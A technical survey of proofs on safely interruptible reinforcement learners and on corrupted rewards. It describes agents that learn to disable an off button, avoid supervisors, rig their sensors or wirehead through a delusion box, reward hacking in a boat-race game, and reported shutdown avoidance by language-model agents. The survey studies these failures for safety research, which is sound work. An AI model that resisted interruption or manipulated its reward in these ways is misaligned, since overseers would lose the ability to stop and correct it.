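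A computable policy of this kind also cannot be even weakly optimal in every computable environment. An environment can run the agent's program to predict its next action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent then gets 0 forever, when it could have got 1 at every step. The agent in the theorem is therefore uncomputable because it has to cope with every computable environment, not because it can be interrupted. If the list of environments were smaller, such as finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, a computer with a random number generator could in principle run the agent.

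### Two changes and a theorem

An operator may try to interrupt at every step, and then the agent can complete a burst only if the override fails several times in a row. Orseau and Armstrong compensate by making bursts more frequent. They replace the probability 1/t with

$$\delta_t = \sqrt{t+1}-\sqrt{t},$$

which is slightly less than 1/(2√t). In its first million steps, the original agent starts about 14 bursts and the modified one about 1,000. No burst in that time is longer than about 14 steps, so the modified agent still explores only a little over 1% of the time. With the original probability, θ would have had to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore 38% of interruptions after a million steps.

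Orseau and Armstrong also make the agent keep to one plan between bursts. The original agent changes its model as soon as an observation contradicts it, while the modified agent waits until the next burst is over. This change simplifies the proof, and they expect the theorem would hold without it.

The theorem states that if θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t+1), the modified agent π^L is safely interruptible in the weak sense in all deterministic computable environments.

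Such an agent has no reason to resist interruption because it chooses the best policy on the assumption that it will carry out every action itself. Its models predict what will happen after each action, regardless of who chose it. If the chess robot planned this way, playing on would be worth 10 and disabling the plug first 9, so it would play on. As with Q-learning, this depends on a correct record of the forced actions.

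### How the proof works

Let π̄ be the best policy for the model on which the agent finally settles. At each step, the gap between the optimal policy π* and the agent's own policy splits into two parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi^L}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-V^{\bar\pi}\big)+\big(V^{\bar\pi}-V^{\pi^L}\big).$$

All the values are true values, starting from the history the interrupted agent produced. The first bracket is the loss from a wrong model, and the second is the loss from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong show that the average of each tends to zero.

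Suppose the average loss from the wrong model did not tend to zero. Then at a substantial fraction of steps, π̄ would be worse than the optimal policy π* by more than some fixed amount ε. At any such step, at least one of π* and π̄, if followed for a fixed number of steps τ, will produce an observation that the model predicted incorrectly. Otherwise the model's values for both policies would be within ε/2 of the truth. Since the model ranks π̄ at least as high as π*, π̄ could then be at most ε worse, which contradicts the assumption. Lattimore and Hutter's version of this lemma considered only π*. Orseau and Armstrong corrected it by including π̄, since a model can be right about π* and still overestimate the value of π̄.

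The agent doesn't know which actions make up the test, but a random burst can hit on them by chance. With m possible actions, the probability that this happens at step k, without interruption, is at least roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{\log k}\Big)^{\tau}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{m}\Big)^{\tau}.$$

The factors are the probabilities that a burst starts, that the override fails τ times in a row, and that the random actions are the right ones. Any fixed power of log k grows more slowly than k^(1/4), so the product eventually exceeds a constant times 1/k^(3/4). The sum of these products is therefore infinite, even over a fixed fraction of the steps. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent carries out the test infinitely often. But a single test would have eliminated the model, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it. If bursts started with the original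 probability of 1/k, the sum would be finite for any test longer than one step, and the argument would fail.

The waiting times can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, a policy that falls short by 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 may need a test of 29 steps. If there are two actions, a random burst gets all 29 right about once in 537 million tries, and the bursts don't reach that length until about step four trillion.

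The loss from exploring is easier to bound. Once the agent has settled on its model, it follows π̄ except during bursts. A burst lowers the value of the steps it occupies and of the steps shortly before it, while its effect on much earlier steps is negligible because of discounting. Orseau and Armstrong count the last (t+1)^(1/8) steps before each burst as affected. Since they expect at most √(t+1) bursts by step t, the expected number of affected steps is at most about

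$$\big((t+1)^{1/8}+\log t\big)\sqrt{t+1},$$

which is a vanishing fraction of t.

Their last step has a small gap. They show that the affected fraction is probably small at any given late step, and conclude that it tends to zero with probability 1. This doesn't follow directly, because their bound on the probability of an exception at step t shrinks only like 1/t^(1/8), and the sum of these bounds is infinite. To close the gap, it is enough to check the fraction at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The sum of the bounds at those steps is finite, and the fraction can at most double between them. Lattimore and Hutter use the same method in their own proof.

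### What the counterexample answers

The theorem shows that even an extremely intelligent agent need not resist interruption. π^L has unlimited computing power and no incentive to resist, while Sarsa, which only fills in a small table, learns to avoid the operator.

Omohundro and Bostrom had made more careful claims. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted such drives in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, but only "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom wrote of "many" intelligent agents and a "fairly wide range of conditions". In π^L, the designers have counteracted the drive by making the agent plan as though nobody will override it. A chess robot that does forecast its own unplugging will still prefer 9 to 1. So the theorem shows that people could design a supremely capable agent without this incentive, but it doesn't show that agents trained by other means will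 lack it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that language-model agents have tried to avoid shutdown in controlled tests, though it identifies no confirmed incidents outside research.

The restriction to deterministic worlds also matters, because in a world with chance events a single surprising observation doesn't necessarily rule out a model. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof doesn't apply to it because it explores at random. But this result covers only learning without interruptions, and extending the 2016 theorem to probabilistic environments would take a further proof.

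Even where the theorem applies, an agent can do very badly. If a robot drives off a ledge during a random burst and can never earn anything again, its gap is zero from then on, because the optimal policy would have to start from the same place. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem, and Leike and Hutter doubt for this reason that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard. They add that it requires excessive exploration, some of it very probably dangerous.

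Finally, the proof treats the agent as separate from its world. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* points out that AIXI has no model of itself and might drop an anvil on itself. π^L has no model of itself either. Its actions can change anything in the environment, but they can't change the interruption mechanism, which is part of its own program. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that can rewrite its own code.

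## What the interruption proofs assume

The theorems assume that the agent learns forever, receives a correct reward, and never factors the operator's override into its calculations. Real operators can rarely meet all three conditions. Failing to meet some of them only slows learning, but failing to meet others gives the agent a reason to avoid the operator again.

### Overrides that have to fail

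The agent must keep trying every action in every state, so the override must keep failing some of the time. Under Orseau and Armstrong's clock-based schedule, a robot ignores a pressed button with probability c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the failure rate after a million steps is 1/13.8, or about 7%. It falls to 5% after 485 million steps and to 1% after about 10⁴³.

These rates apply to each step separately, so a long interruption is likely to fail at some step. Around the millionth step, a ten-step override holds throughout only 47% of the time. If a designer lowers c′ to 0.01, the failure rate at a million steps drops to 0.07% and the theorem still holds. But the robot then tries a blocked action a hundred times less often, so it learns most slowly about the places where the operator steps in.

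The proof requires the robot to try every action infinitely often even in dangerous states, such as the edge of a cliff where the operator interrupts it. The robot can try "step forward" there only when the override fails. If it never does, its table keeps the initial value for that action. A low initial value is harmless, but a high one makes the robot keep returning to the edge, relying on the operator to stop it each time. The robot must also be able to climb back up after a fall, because the theorem doesn't cover a fall that destroys it.

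### Interruptions that end

Safe interruptibility compares two futures in which the agent acts again without interference. After a permanent shutdown there is no such future, and the shutdown's effect on learning depends on how it is recorded. Suppose the designers train the warehouse robot over many runs, and each step outside has a 0.5 chance of being followed by a shutdown that ends the run. If they record each shutdown as the end of the task, the update has no next state and counts the future as 0. Carrying until the shutdown is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, instead of 10, so even a Q-learning robot will stay indoors and sort. The designers could avoid this by treating the shutdown as a gap in the record and using the table's current value for the state in which the robot stopped.

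Orseau and Armstrong wanted people to be able to interrupt an agent during learning because the agent may have to adapt to a changing environment. But their Q-learning theorem covers only a fixed MDP. It also requires learning rates to shrink towards zero, which an agent that has to keep adapting cannot allow.

### When the operator knows more than the reward

The theorems also assume that the reward is correct. Suppose the reward leaves out the safety of passers-by, and the operator stops the robot whenever it drives at someone. Each stop is evidence of what the designers want, but a safely interruptible robot's learning rule discards that evidence. The robot will learn the best policy for the reward it has, so it will drive at people again as soon as the operator stops watching.

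By contrast, many robot-learning methods assume that nobody has written down the reward, and they train the robot to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that the success of this training depends on how much the interventions reveal. If a supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, the robot can avoid interventions only by doing the task. But if the supervisor steps in only when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground, the lander can also avoid interventions by never landing, and one trained with a standard method learned to do this. Pronovost and colleagues added a penalty for departing from an earlier, partly competent policy, and the lander then completed the task.

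Interventions should not change the agent's values if the reward is right. If it is wrong, they may be the best evidence available, but an agent that learns from them has a motive to avoid them, either by doing the task better or by staying out of the supervisor's sight.

### What the agent knows about the button

Orseau and Armstrong place the override inside the agent's program. Recent guidance uses the word interruptibility more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the mechanism. It advises developers to build overrides as system-level privileges that work outside the agent's reasoning loop. This protects the override from tampering but doesn't determine what the agent learns when somebody uses it.

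In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) tested this with a Q-learning agent in a small grid. The agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in a blue cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walks a circuit and sometimes presses a red button, and a remote control then moves the agent away from the blue cell. The agent can prevent this by going to the button and disabling it.

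When nobody pressed the button, the agent scored 9,967 in a trial of 1,000 steps, which means it took three steps to reach the blue cell. When the presses began only after training, its score fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button. When the presses began during training, it learned to disable the button first, which added only two steps, and scored 9,945.

This was ordinary Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible. The likely explanation is that the table recorded the remote control's moves as results of the agent's own actions. The proof assumes this does not happen.

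Riedl and Harrison propose continuing the episode in a simulation. When someone presses the button, software disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual copy of the world. The agent keeps working and collecting reward there while the operator drives the real robot to safety.

The return to the real world is harder, because an agent that resumed control far from the blue cell would lose reward on the way back. Before the original agent leaves the simulation, a copy that has stopped learning drives the real robot to a state with the highest reward the agent has observed. With this procedure the agent never learned to disable the button, and it recorded the full 9,967 points even though the robot spent 263 steps away from its work. When Riedl and Harrison let the agent return immediately, its score dropped to 9,758, but it still did not disable the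 button. After they moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell, the agent that returned immediately disabled the button every time, which the full procedure prevented.

Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method always works, and a grid is much easier to simulate than a warehouse. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the simulated task is harder than the real one, or to press it if the simulated task is easier. The method also corrupts the reward by design, since for those 263 steps the agent received full reward for work that nobody did. They concede that they can't promise anything about an agent that can inspect and modify its own circuitry or code.

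Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raises a similar objection to the 2016 paper in *Interruptibility*. He treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the part that stops a learner from avoiding interruptions after it has experienced some. That part does not cover an AI that foresees an interruption before anyone has pressed the button, or one that examines its own code and finds no reason to keep the lines that make it interruptible.

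The universal agent in the 2016 paper partly addresses the point about foresight. It plans ahead and still doesn't resist interruption, but only because it leaves the override out of its plans. Neither theorem addresses the point about code.

### No reason to keep the button working

Even if every condition holds, the agent is only indifferent to the button, so it has no incentive to disable the button or to keep it working. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, an agent that has never experienced a press leaves the button alone because disabling it would waste steps. The same agent would cut the button's cable if the cable lay across the shortest route to the blue cell.

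*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes indifference from ignorance, in which an agent behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen, but says the two are equivalent in a certain sense. It lists Orseau and Armstrong's algorithms under indifference, although their definition sounds more like ignorance. Either way, the agent has no reason to maintain the button or build one into other machines, a failure that *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* also reports for its own version of indifference. Later designs try to give the agent a reason to do both.

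### From tables to networks with memory

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent stores its value estimates in a table. Updating one entry doesn't change the others, so if interruptions keep sending a robot to the same few states, the entries for those states merely become accurate sooner. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest that it could learn more often from stored experiences that came long after the last interruption, but leave this to future work.

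A table also requires the agent to know which state it is in. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues note in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that earlier work on safe interruptibility assumed perfect perception. They add an adversary alongside the agent and the operator, and find a trade-off between the probability that the agent follows the optimal policy in the limit and the probability that it escapes a danger the adversary creates.

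An agent that sees only part of its situation needs a memory, which an override can also disturb. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying through traffic with incomplete information about other aircraft. A neural network steered the drone and updated a memory at every step. In the main experiment, a supervisor took over for 10 or 20 steps, with θ equal to 1. The researchers paired each flight with one that had the same starting conditions but no override.

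The override made collisions more likely after the drone regained control, and its memory held less recoverable information about the task. Both flights used the same trained network, so the difference did not come from new learning. Conrad and colleagues think the effect persists because of a feedback loop, in which a disturbed memory leads to different actions, which change what the network observes and remembers next. They also built networks that receive a signal when a supervisor has replaced their action. The best of these had 74% fewer collisions after an override than the standard network. This failure differs from Sarsa's because the drone was not avoiding its supervisor, but it still means that an operator who hands back control cannot count on the drone to fly as well as it did before.

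Orseau and Armstrong left two cases open: scheduled interruptions and policy search. If an operator shuts a robot down at two every night, the robot should first put down any box it is carrying. That requires planning for the interruption, which a safely interruptible agent doesn't do, and they thought this case might need a completely different solution. Langlois and Everitt later showed that policy search methods that score whole policies by the total reward they collect do adapt to overrides.

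### Several learners on one road

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from a reward for speed and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns that it travels faster if it tailgates. Adam can still brake, but is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

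Bob never interrupted anything, so a safely interruptible algorithm in each car would not have helped. For Bob's car, Adam's car is part of the environment, and Adam's braking changes how that environment behaves. The single-agent proof relied on interruptions leaving the environment unchanged.

The old definition also breaks down, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and several agents learning together may never settle on an optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which protects the individual learning steps instead of the final result. It has two conditions. For some sequence θ_t that rises to 1, the agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often. And for each agent i,

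$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\big)=P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\big).$$

In words, given all m agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table must not depend on θ. This has to hold for every initiation function and interruption policy, including any that Adam might choose to teach Bob's car bad habits. The definition guarantees less than the old one, because interruptions can still make the agents update some entries more often than others and, if the group has several stable patterns it could settle into, push it towards a particular one.

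Exploration also gets harder with more agents. Suppose an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and the agents follow the clock-based schedules with both constants at 1. Near the millionth step, a single agent is free and exploring about once in 190 steps, two agents are free and exploring together about once in 36,000, and three about once in 7 million. These rates are still high enough for a proof about the limit.

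El Mhamdi and colleagues' alternative schedule, which counts visits to a state, has an error. It divides by the m-th root of the number of visits, n, for both exploration and compliance. The chance that all m agents are free and exploring then shrinks like 1/n², not 1/n as they state in their proof, so the sum of these chances is finite. Using the 2m-th root would fix the error, and for one agent this is the square root that Orseau and Armstrong use.

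The definition holds for *joint-action learners*, which observe every agent's action and keep a separate value for each combination of actions. If Bob's car detects that Adam's car braked, it can credit the result to that combination, whether Adam or the software chose to brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for any neutral learning rule, such as Q-learning, with enough exploration. The drawback is that the table of values grows very large, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations in every state. The guarantee can fail if an agent chooses its actions by predicting the others' strategies, because interruptions affect those predictions.

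*Independent learners* keep values only for their own actions, and even Q-learning fails for them. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. The operator tries to force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and explores 10% of the time by choosing at random. Without interruptions it plays 0 in 5% of rounds, so the first agent is rewarded in 5% of the rounds in which it plays 0. With θ = 0.9, the override fails 10% of the time, and the second agent plays 0 only when the override fails and exploration selects 0. The first agent is then rewarded for 0 only 0.5% of the time, so its estimate of the value of 0 depends on θ.

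The remedy is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was overridden, and to drop the steps in which one was. In the matching game, the second agent then plays 0 in 5% of the remaining rounds, whatever the value of θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with this pruning, independent learners also satisfy the definition if they use a neutral rule and explore enough.

This looks like the deletion that *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* warned against in its example from the Agent Foundations forum. In that example, the operator interrupted only in a bad state, so the designers were in effect selecting the data by outcome when they deleted entire interrupted episodes.

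El Mhamdi and colleagues delete single steps instead. The override takes effect before the environment responds, so the next state and reward depend only on the current state and everyone's actions, whether or not somebody forced the step. In the forum example, the step that leads into the bad state stays in the data because nobody had overridden the agent yet, and only the forced steps inside the bad state are deleted. The agent still learns how often the action leads there, and it learns what the bad state is worth when the override fails. Pruning therefore also needs θ to stay below 1.

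The signal has to mark the right step, because if a log instead marks the step that led into trouble, pruning again selects data by outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that an agent whose data omit every step into some state will learn that the state is unreachable.

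## Proofs that corrupted rewards can defeat any learner

Everitt and colleagues drop the interruption theorems' assumption that the reward is correct, and the first half of their 2017 paper proves two negative results. If there is no limit on how the reward can be corrupted, every agent does badly in some environment. Even if the reward is wrong in at most two places, an agent that knows this and tries to allow for it can do almost as badly as possible. Earlier work had studied the narrower problem of an agent that itself interferes with the signals it receives.

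### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives idealised agents similar to AIXI a *delusion box*, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box. The box applies that program to whatever the world sends back and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

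An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain outcome will feed itself the observations that count as success, and one whose goal is to predict its inputs will replace them with something predictable. Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing new about the world from the output of its own program.

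The reward maximiser doesn't even need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The first exceeds the second once

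$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is about 71% sure the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the reward maximiser is not impaired, because it has to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact. This matters when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since its reward is already at the maximum and only a change to its code could lower it.

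### Reward as evidence

The reward maximiser uses the box because its only objective is a high reading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent with a different objective. It assumes that an unknown utility function describes what its designers value, treats each reward as evidence about that function, and tries to bring about states with high utility. They call this approach value reinforcement learning.

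On its own, the change achieves nothing, as Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows. Suppose the agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a loss and the second assigns +1. The first is correct, and the agent gives it a probability of 2/3. The agent considers losing on purpose and rigging its sensor to read 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent foresees that it will become certain of that function, and it values the plan at 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the agent loses the game and rigs the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

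The proposed remedy compares two predictions of the agent's next reward. One comes from the agent's model of the world, which includes its sensors, and the other from its beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could lead to. If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, its model of the world predicts a reward of 1 for certain, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Under any permitted action, a loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In general, the value of a permitted action depends only on the states it may lead to and the agent's existing beliefs about utility, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the evidence.

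The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers have to supply two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor works. The proof also assumes that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. This assumption excludes the robot that goes into the shower to clean it and accidentally short-circuits its sensor. The 2017 paper does not make this assumption.

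### A boat, a shower, a seized channel and a misread human

The first of Everitt and colleagues' four motivating cases comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

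An agent may be able to exploit any reward that only approximates the intended one. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that when an agent has a sufficiently large set of policies to choose from, some change of policy will raise the substitute reward while lowering the true reward, unless the substitute is trivial or equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem.

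The second case is the robot in the shower. In the third, known as *wireheading*, an intelligent agent takes control of its reward channel and sends itself the maximum reward. In the fourth, an agent using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) receives no reward signal and has to infer the reward from a human supervisor's actions. In one state, the agent always misreads the supervisor's action as a wish to stay there, so it overrates that state.

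These failures have different causes. In the boat race, the game counts points exactly as its programmers intended, whereas the shower damages a sensor and the wireheading agent acts on purpose. But in all four cases the agent consistently overrates certain states, so Everitt and colleagues use one model for all of them.

### A model with two rewards

A *corrupt reward MDP* (CRMDP) is an ordinary MDP with an added corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. With a dot for true and a hat for observed rewards,

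$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In the shower, C turns every reward into 1, but it changes nothing in states where the sensor works. There are finitely many states, and rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1.

The agent always knows which state it is in, and the corruption function C stays the same over time. The agent can therefore enter a state where its reward is wrong, but it can't change C. This setup covers wireheading if we count "the agent has seized the reward channel" as a state. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can alter C, as when it builds a delusion box around itself.

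The agent doesn't know which CRMDP it faces, only that it belongs to some class 𝓜. To measure performance, let G_t(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect in the CRMDP μ over t steps, with no discounting. The *regret* of π is what it loses compared with a policy that knew μ from the start:

$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi')-G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

The worst-case regret of π is its largest regret across all CRMDPs in the class. If the true reward is 0.8 per step for housework and 0 for standing in the shower, a robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 0.8 per step.

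### The mirrored world

The first negative result is a *No Free Lunch theorem*, a name for proofs that no method does well on every problem. If the class allows every possible true reward function and corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) illustrates the idea with a game. One of two buttons earns a point in each round, and a scorekeeper tells the player what each press earned. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so the player can't find out which is true by playing more rounds.

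The house robot faces the same difficulty. Its readings fit the world its designers have in mind, but they fit a mirrored world equally well:

| | Observed reward | True reward in the designers' world | True reward in the mirrored world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housework | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirrored world the shower reading is correct, and the sensor overstates the value of housework. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it does housework, it has no regret in the designers' world and a regret of 0.8 per step in the mirrored one. If it stays in the shower, the two regrets are swapped. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected regret is 0.4 per step in each world. The two regrets add up to 0.8 per step whatever the robot does.

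The general proof builds the mirrored world by reversing the true reward and adjusting the corruption to compensate:

$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

The observed reward in the mirrored world is then

$$C^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big)=C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)=\hat R(s),$$

exactly as before. The theorem requires evenly spaced reward values from 0 to 1, so that 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is. Since the class contains all reward and corruption functions, it contains the mirror μ⁻ of every μ.

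The policy π sees the same observations in μ and μ⁻ and acts in the same way. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over t steps they add up to t. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can collect in μ. The policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻ and collects t − m there. The two regrets of π therefore add up to

$$\big[M-G_t(\mu,\pi)\big]+\big[(t-m)-(t-G_t(\mu,\pi))\big]=M-m.$$

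At least one of them must be half of M − m or more. But M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in μ. If we choose the μ for which this is largest, we get the theorem:

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,t).$$

The argument holds for any policy π, however long it runs, including one that learns from its whole history and one that acts at random.

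One half is only a lower bound, and the actual figure can be much higher. Suppose an agent can move to any of ten rooms in one step, and its sensor reads the same in all of them. The agent learns nothing from the readings, and there must be some room where it spends at most a tenth of its time. The class includes a world where that room is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, so the agent's regret in that world is at least 0.9 per step. An agent that picks a room at random each step has an expected regret of at most 0.9 per step in every world, so no agent can have a lower worst-case regret than one that chooses at random.

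In their conclusion, Everitt and colleagues say the theorem shows that no agent can outperform a random one without assumptions about the corruption. This claim is stronger than the theorem and isn't always true. Suppose there are two rooms, and nine of the ten available actions lead to the second. An agent that picks actions at random spends 90% of its time in the second room, so its worst-case regret is 0.9 per step. An agent that divides its time equally between the rooms has a worst-case regret of 0.5 per step.

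A preference for simpler explanations doesn't always let a learner dismiss mirrored worlds as far-fetched. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this for a learner that tries to work out what people want from what they do. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Someone who pursues a goal with ordinary human competence behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it, and the second description is about as short as the first. An even shorter description says that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A preference for simplicity therefore can't identify the right reward function, and the bound of one half carries over to this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the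 learner needs assumptions about human values or rationality that it can't get from observation.

### Making the problem easier

Everitt and colleagues don't find their first theorem surprising, because the observed reward has no connection with the true one if every corruption function is possible. They therefore limit corruption by assuming that the designers know of certain *safe* states where the reward is correct, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. All other states are *risky*, but at most q of them are corrupt.

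(It might seem more natural to assume that the observed reward is never far from the true one. But none of the four motivating cases would satisfy that, since a corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and a true reward of 0.)

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" also assumes an easy environment. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in a state for any length of time. High rewards are also common, in the sense that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. So at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least nine tenths have 0.1 or more. Without this condition, the only good state might be a corrupt one that looks worthless, and no agent could be expected to find it.

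Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks seldom let an agent earn its reward by staying put. But the assumptions make a negative result stronger, because an agent's failure under such favourable conditions can hardly be due to the environment.

### Two agents that settle in the wrong place

The second theorem concerns two ideal agents. Both begin with a prior that gives some probability to every CRMDP in the class, and both update it by Bayes' rule. The *RL agent* maximises expected observed reward. In simple settings, Q-learning converges to the same behaviour. The *CR agent* maximises expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence. If it concludes that a state's high observed reward is probably false, it avoids that state. CIRL can be seen as an attempt to build CR agents.

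One would expect at least the CR agent to do well when corruption is limited and the environment is easy. Everitt and colleagues prove that it may not. For any number n of risky states, with n ≥ q > 1, there is a class that satisfies all the assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case regret that tends to

$$1-\frac1n$$

per step. With 100 risky states this is 0.99. (The shorter version by Everitt and colleagues puts the total number of states in place of n, but the proof uses only the risky ones.)

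An example with 100 risky rooms shows how the proof works. The agent can enter any room in one step. The possible rewards are 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and the sensor is wrong in at most two rooms. Any safe states have the lowest reward, 0.01, so the agent gains nothing by retreating to them. Suppose the agent visits every room and the sensor shows each possible reward once.

The RL agent then settles in the room that reads 1. But the same readings would appear in a world where the sensor swaps the values of the top and bottom rooms, so the room that reads 1 is worth 0.01 and the room that reads 0.01 is worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt in this world, and high rewards are as common as before, so it satisfies every assumption. The agent collects 0.01 per step there, while an agent that knew the true rewards would collect 1.

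The CR agent might distrust a perfect score and settle in the room that reads 0.97. But the class also contains a world where that room is worth 0.01 and the room reading 0.01 is worth 1. The readings are the same in that world, so the agent makes the same choice and again has a regret of 0.99. However the agent weighs the evidence, it prefers some room, and in some world that room is one of the worst. If it prefers the room with the lowest reading, this can happen even when the sensor is accurate.

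For the CR agent, the theorem requires a condition on the prior. In at least one CRMDP in the class, once the agent has observed the reward in every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward under its beliefs than all the others. A prior chosen at random meets this condition with probability one. The exceptions are some very even priors, under which several states tie for the highest expected true reward.

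The theorem describes the worst case, which the agent may have good reason to think unlikely. If a CR agent is 99% sure that its chosen room is as good as it looks, and 99% is the right figure, it will usually do well. By definition, it maximizes expected true reward under its own beliefs. But if the designers give it beliefs that underestimate how often high readings are false, the agent can't discover the mistake by collecting more rewards.

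This is why treating reward as evidence isn't enough. The CR agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but all its evidence about a room comes from the sensor in that room. The result doesn't contradict Everitt and Hutter, whose agent had a sensor that was reliable unless the agent tampered with it. The result doesn't apply if the designers know exactly how the observed reward depends on the true one, because they can then define a correct reward instead.

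### Using the neighbours

An agent could do better if it could learn about a room from elsewhere, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. It could also do better by choosing at random among the many rooms with good readings, which is the idea behind quantilisation. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, get the missing information by assuming that the true reward changes smoothly from state to state and that corrupt readings stand out as spikes.

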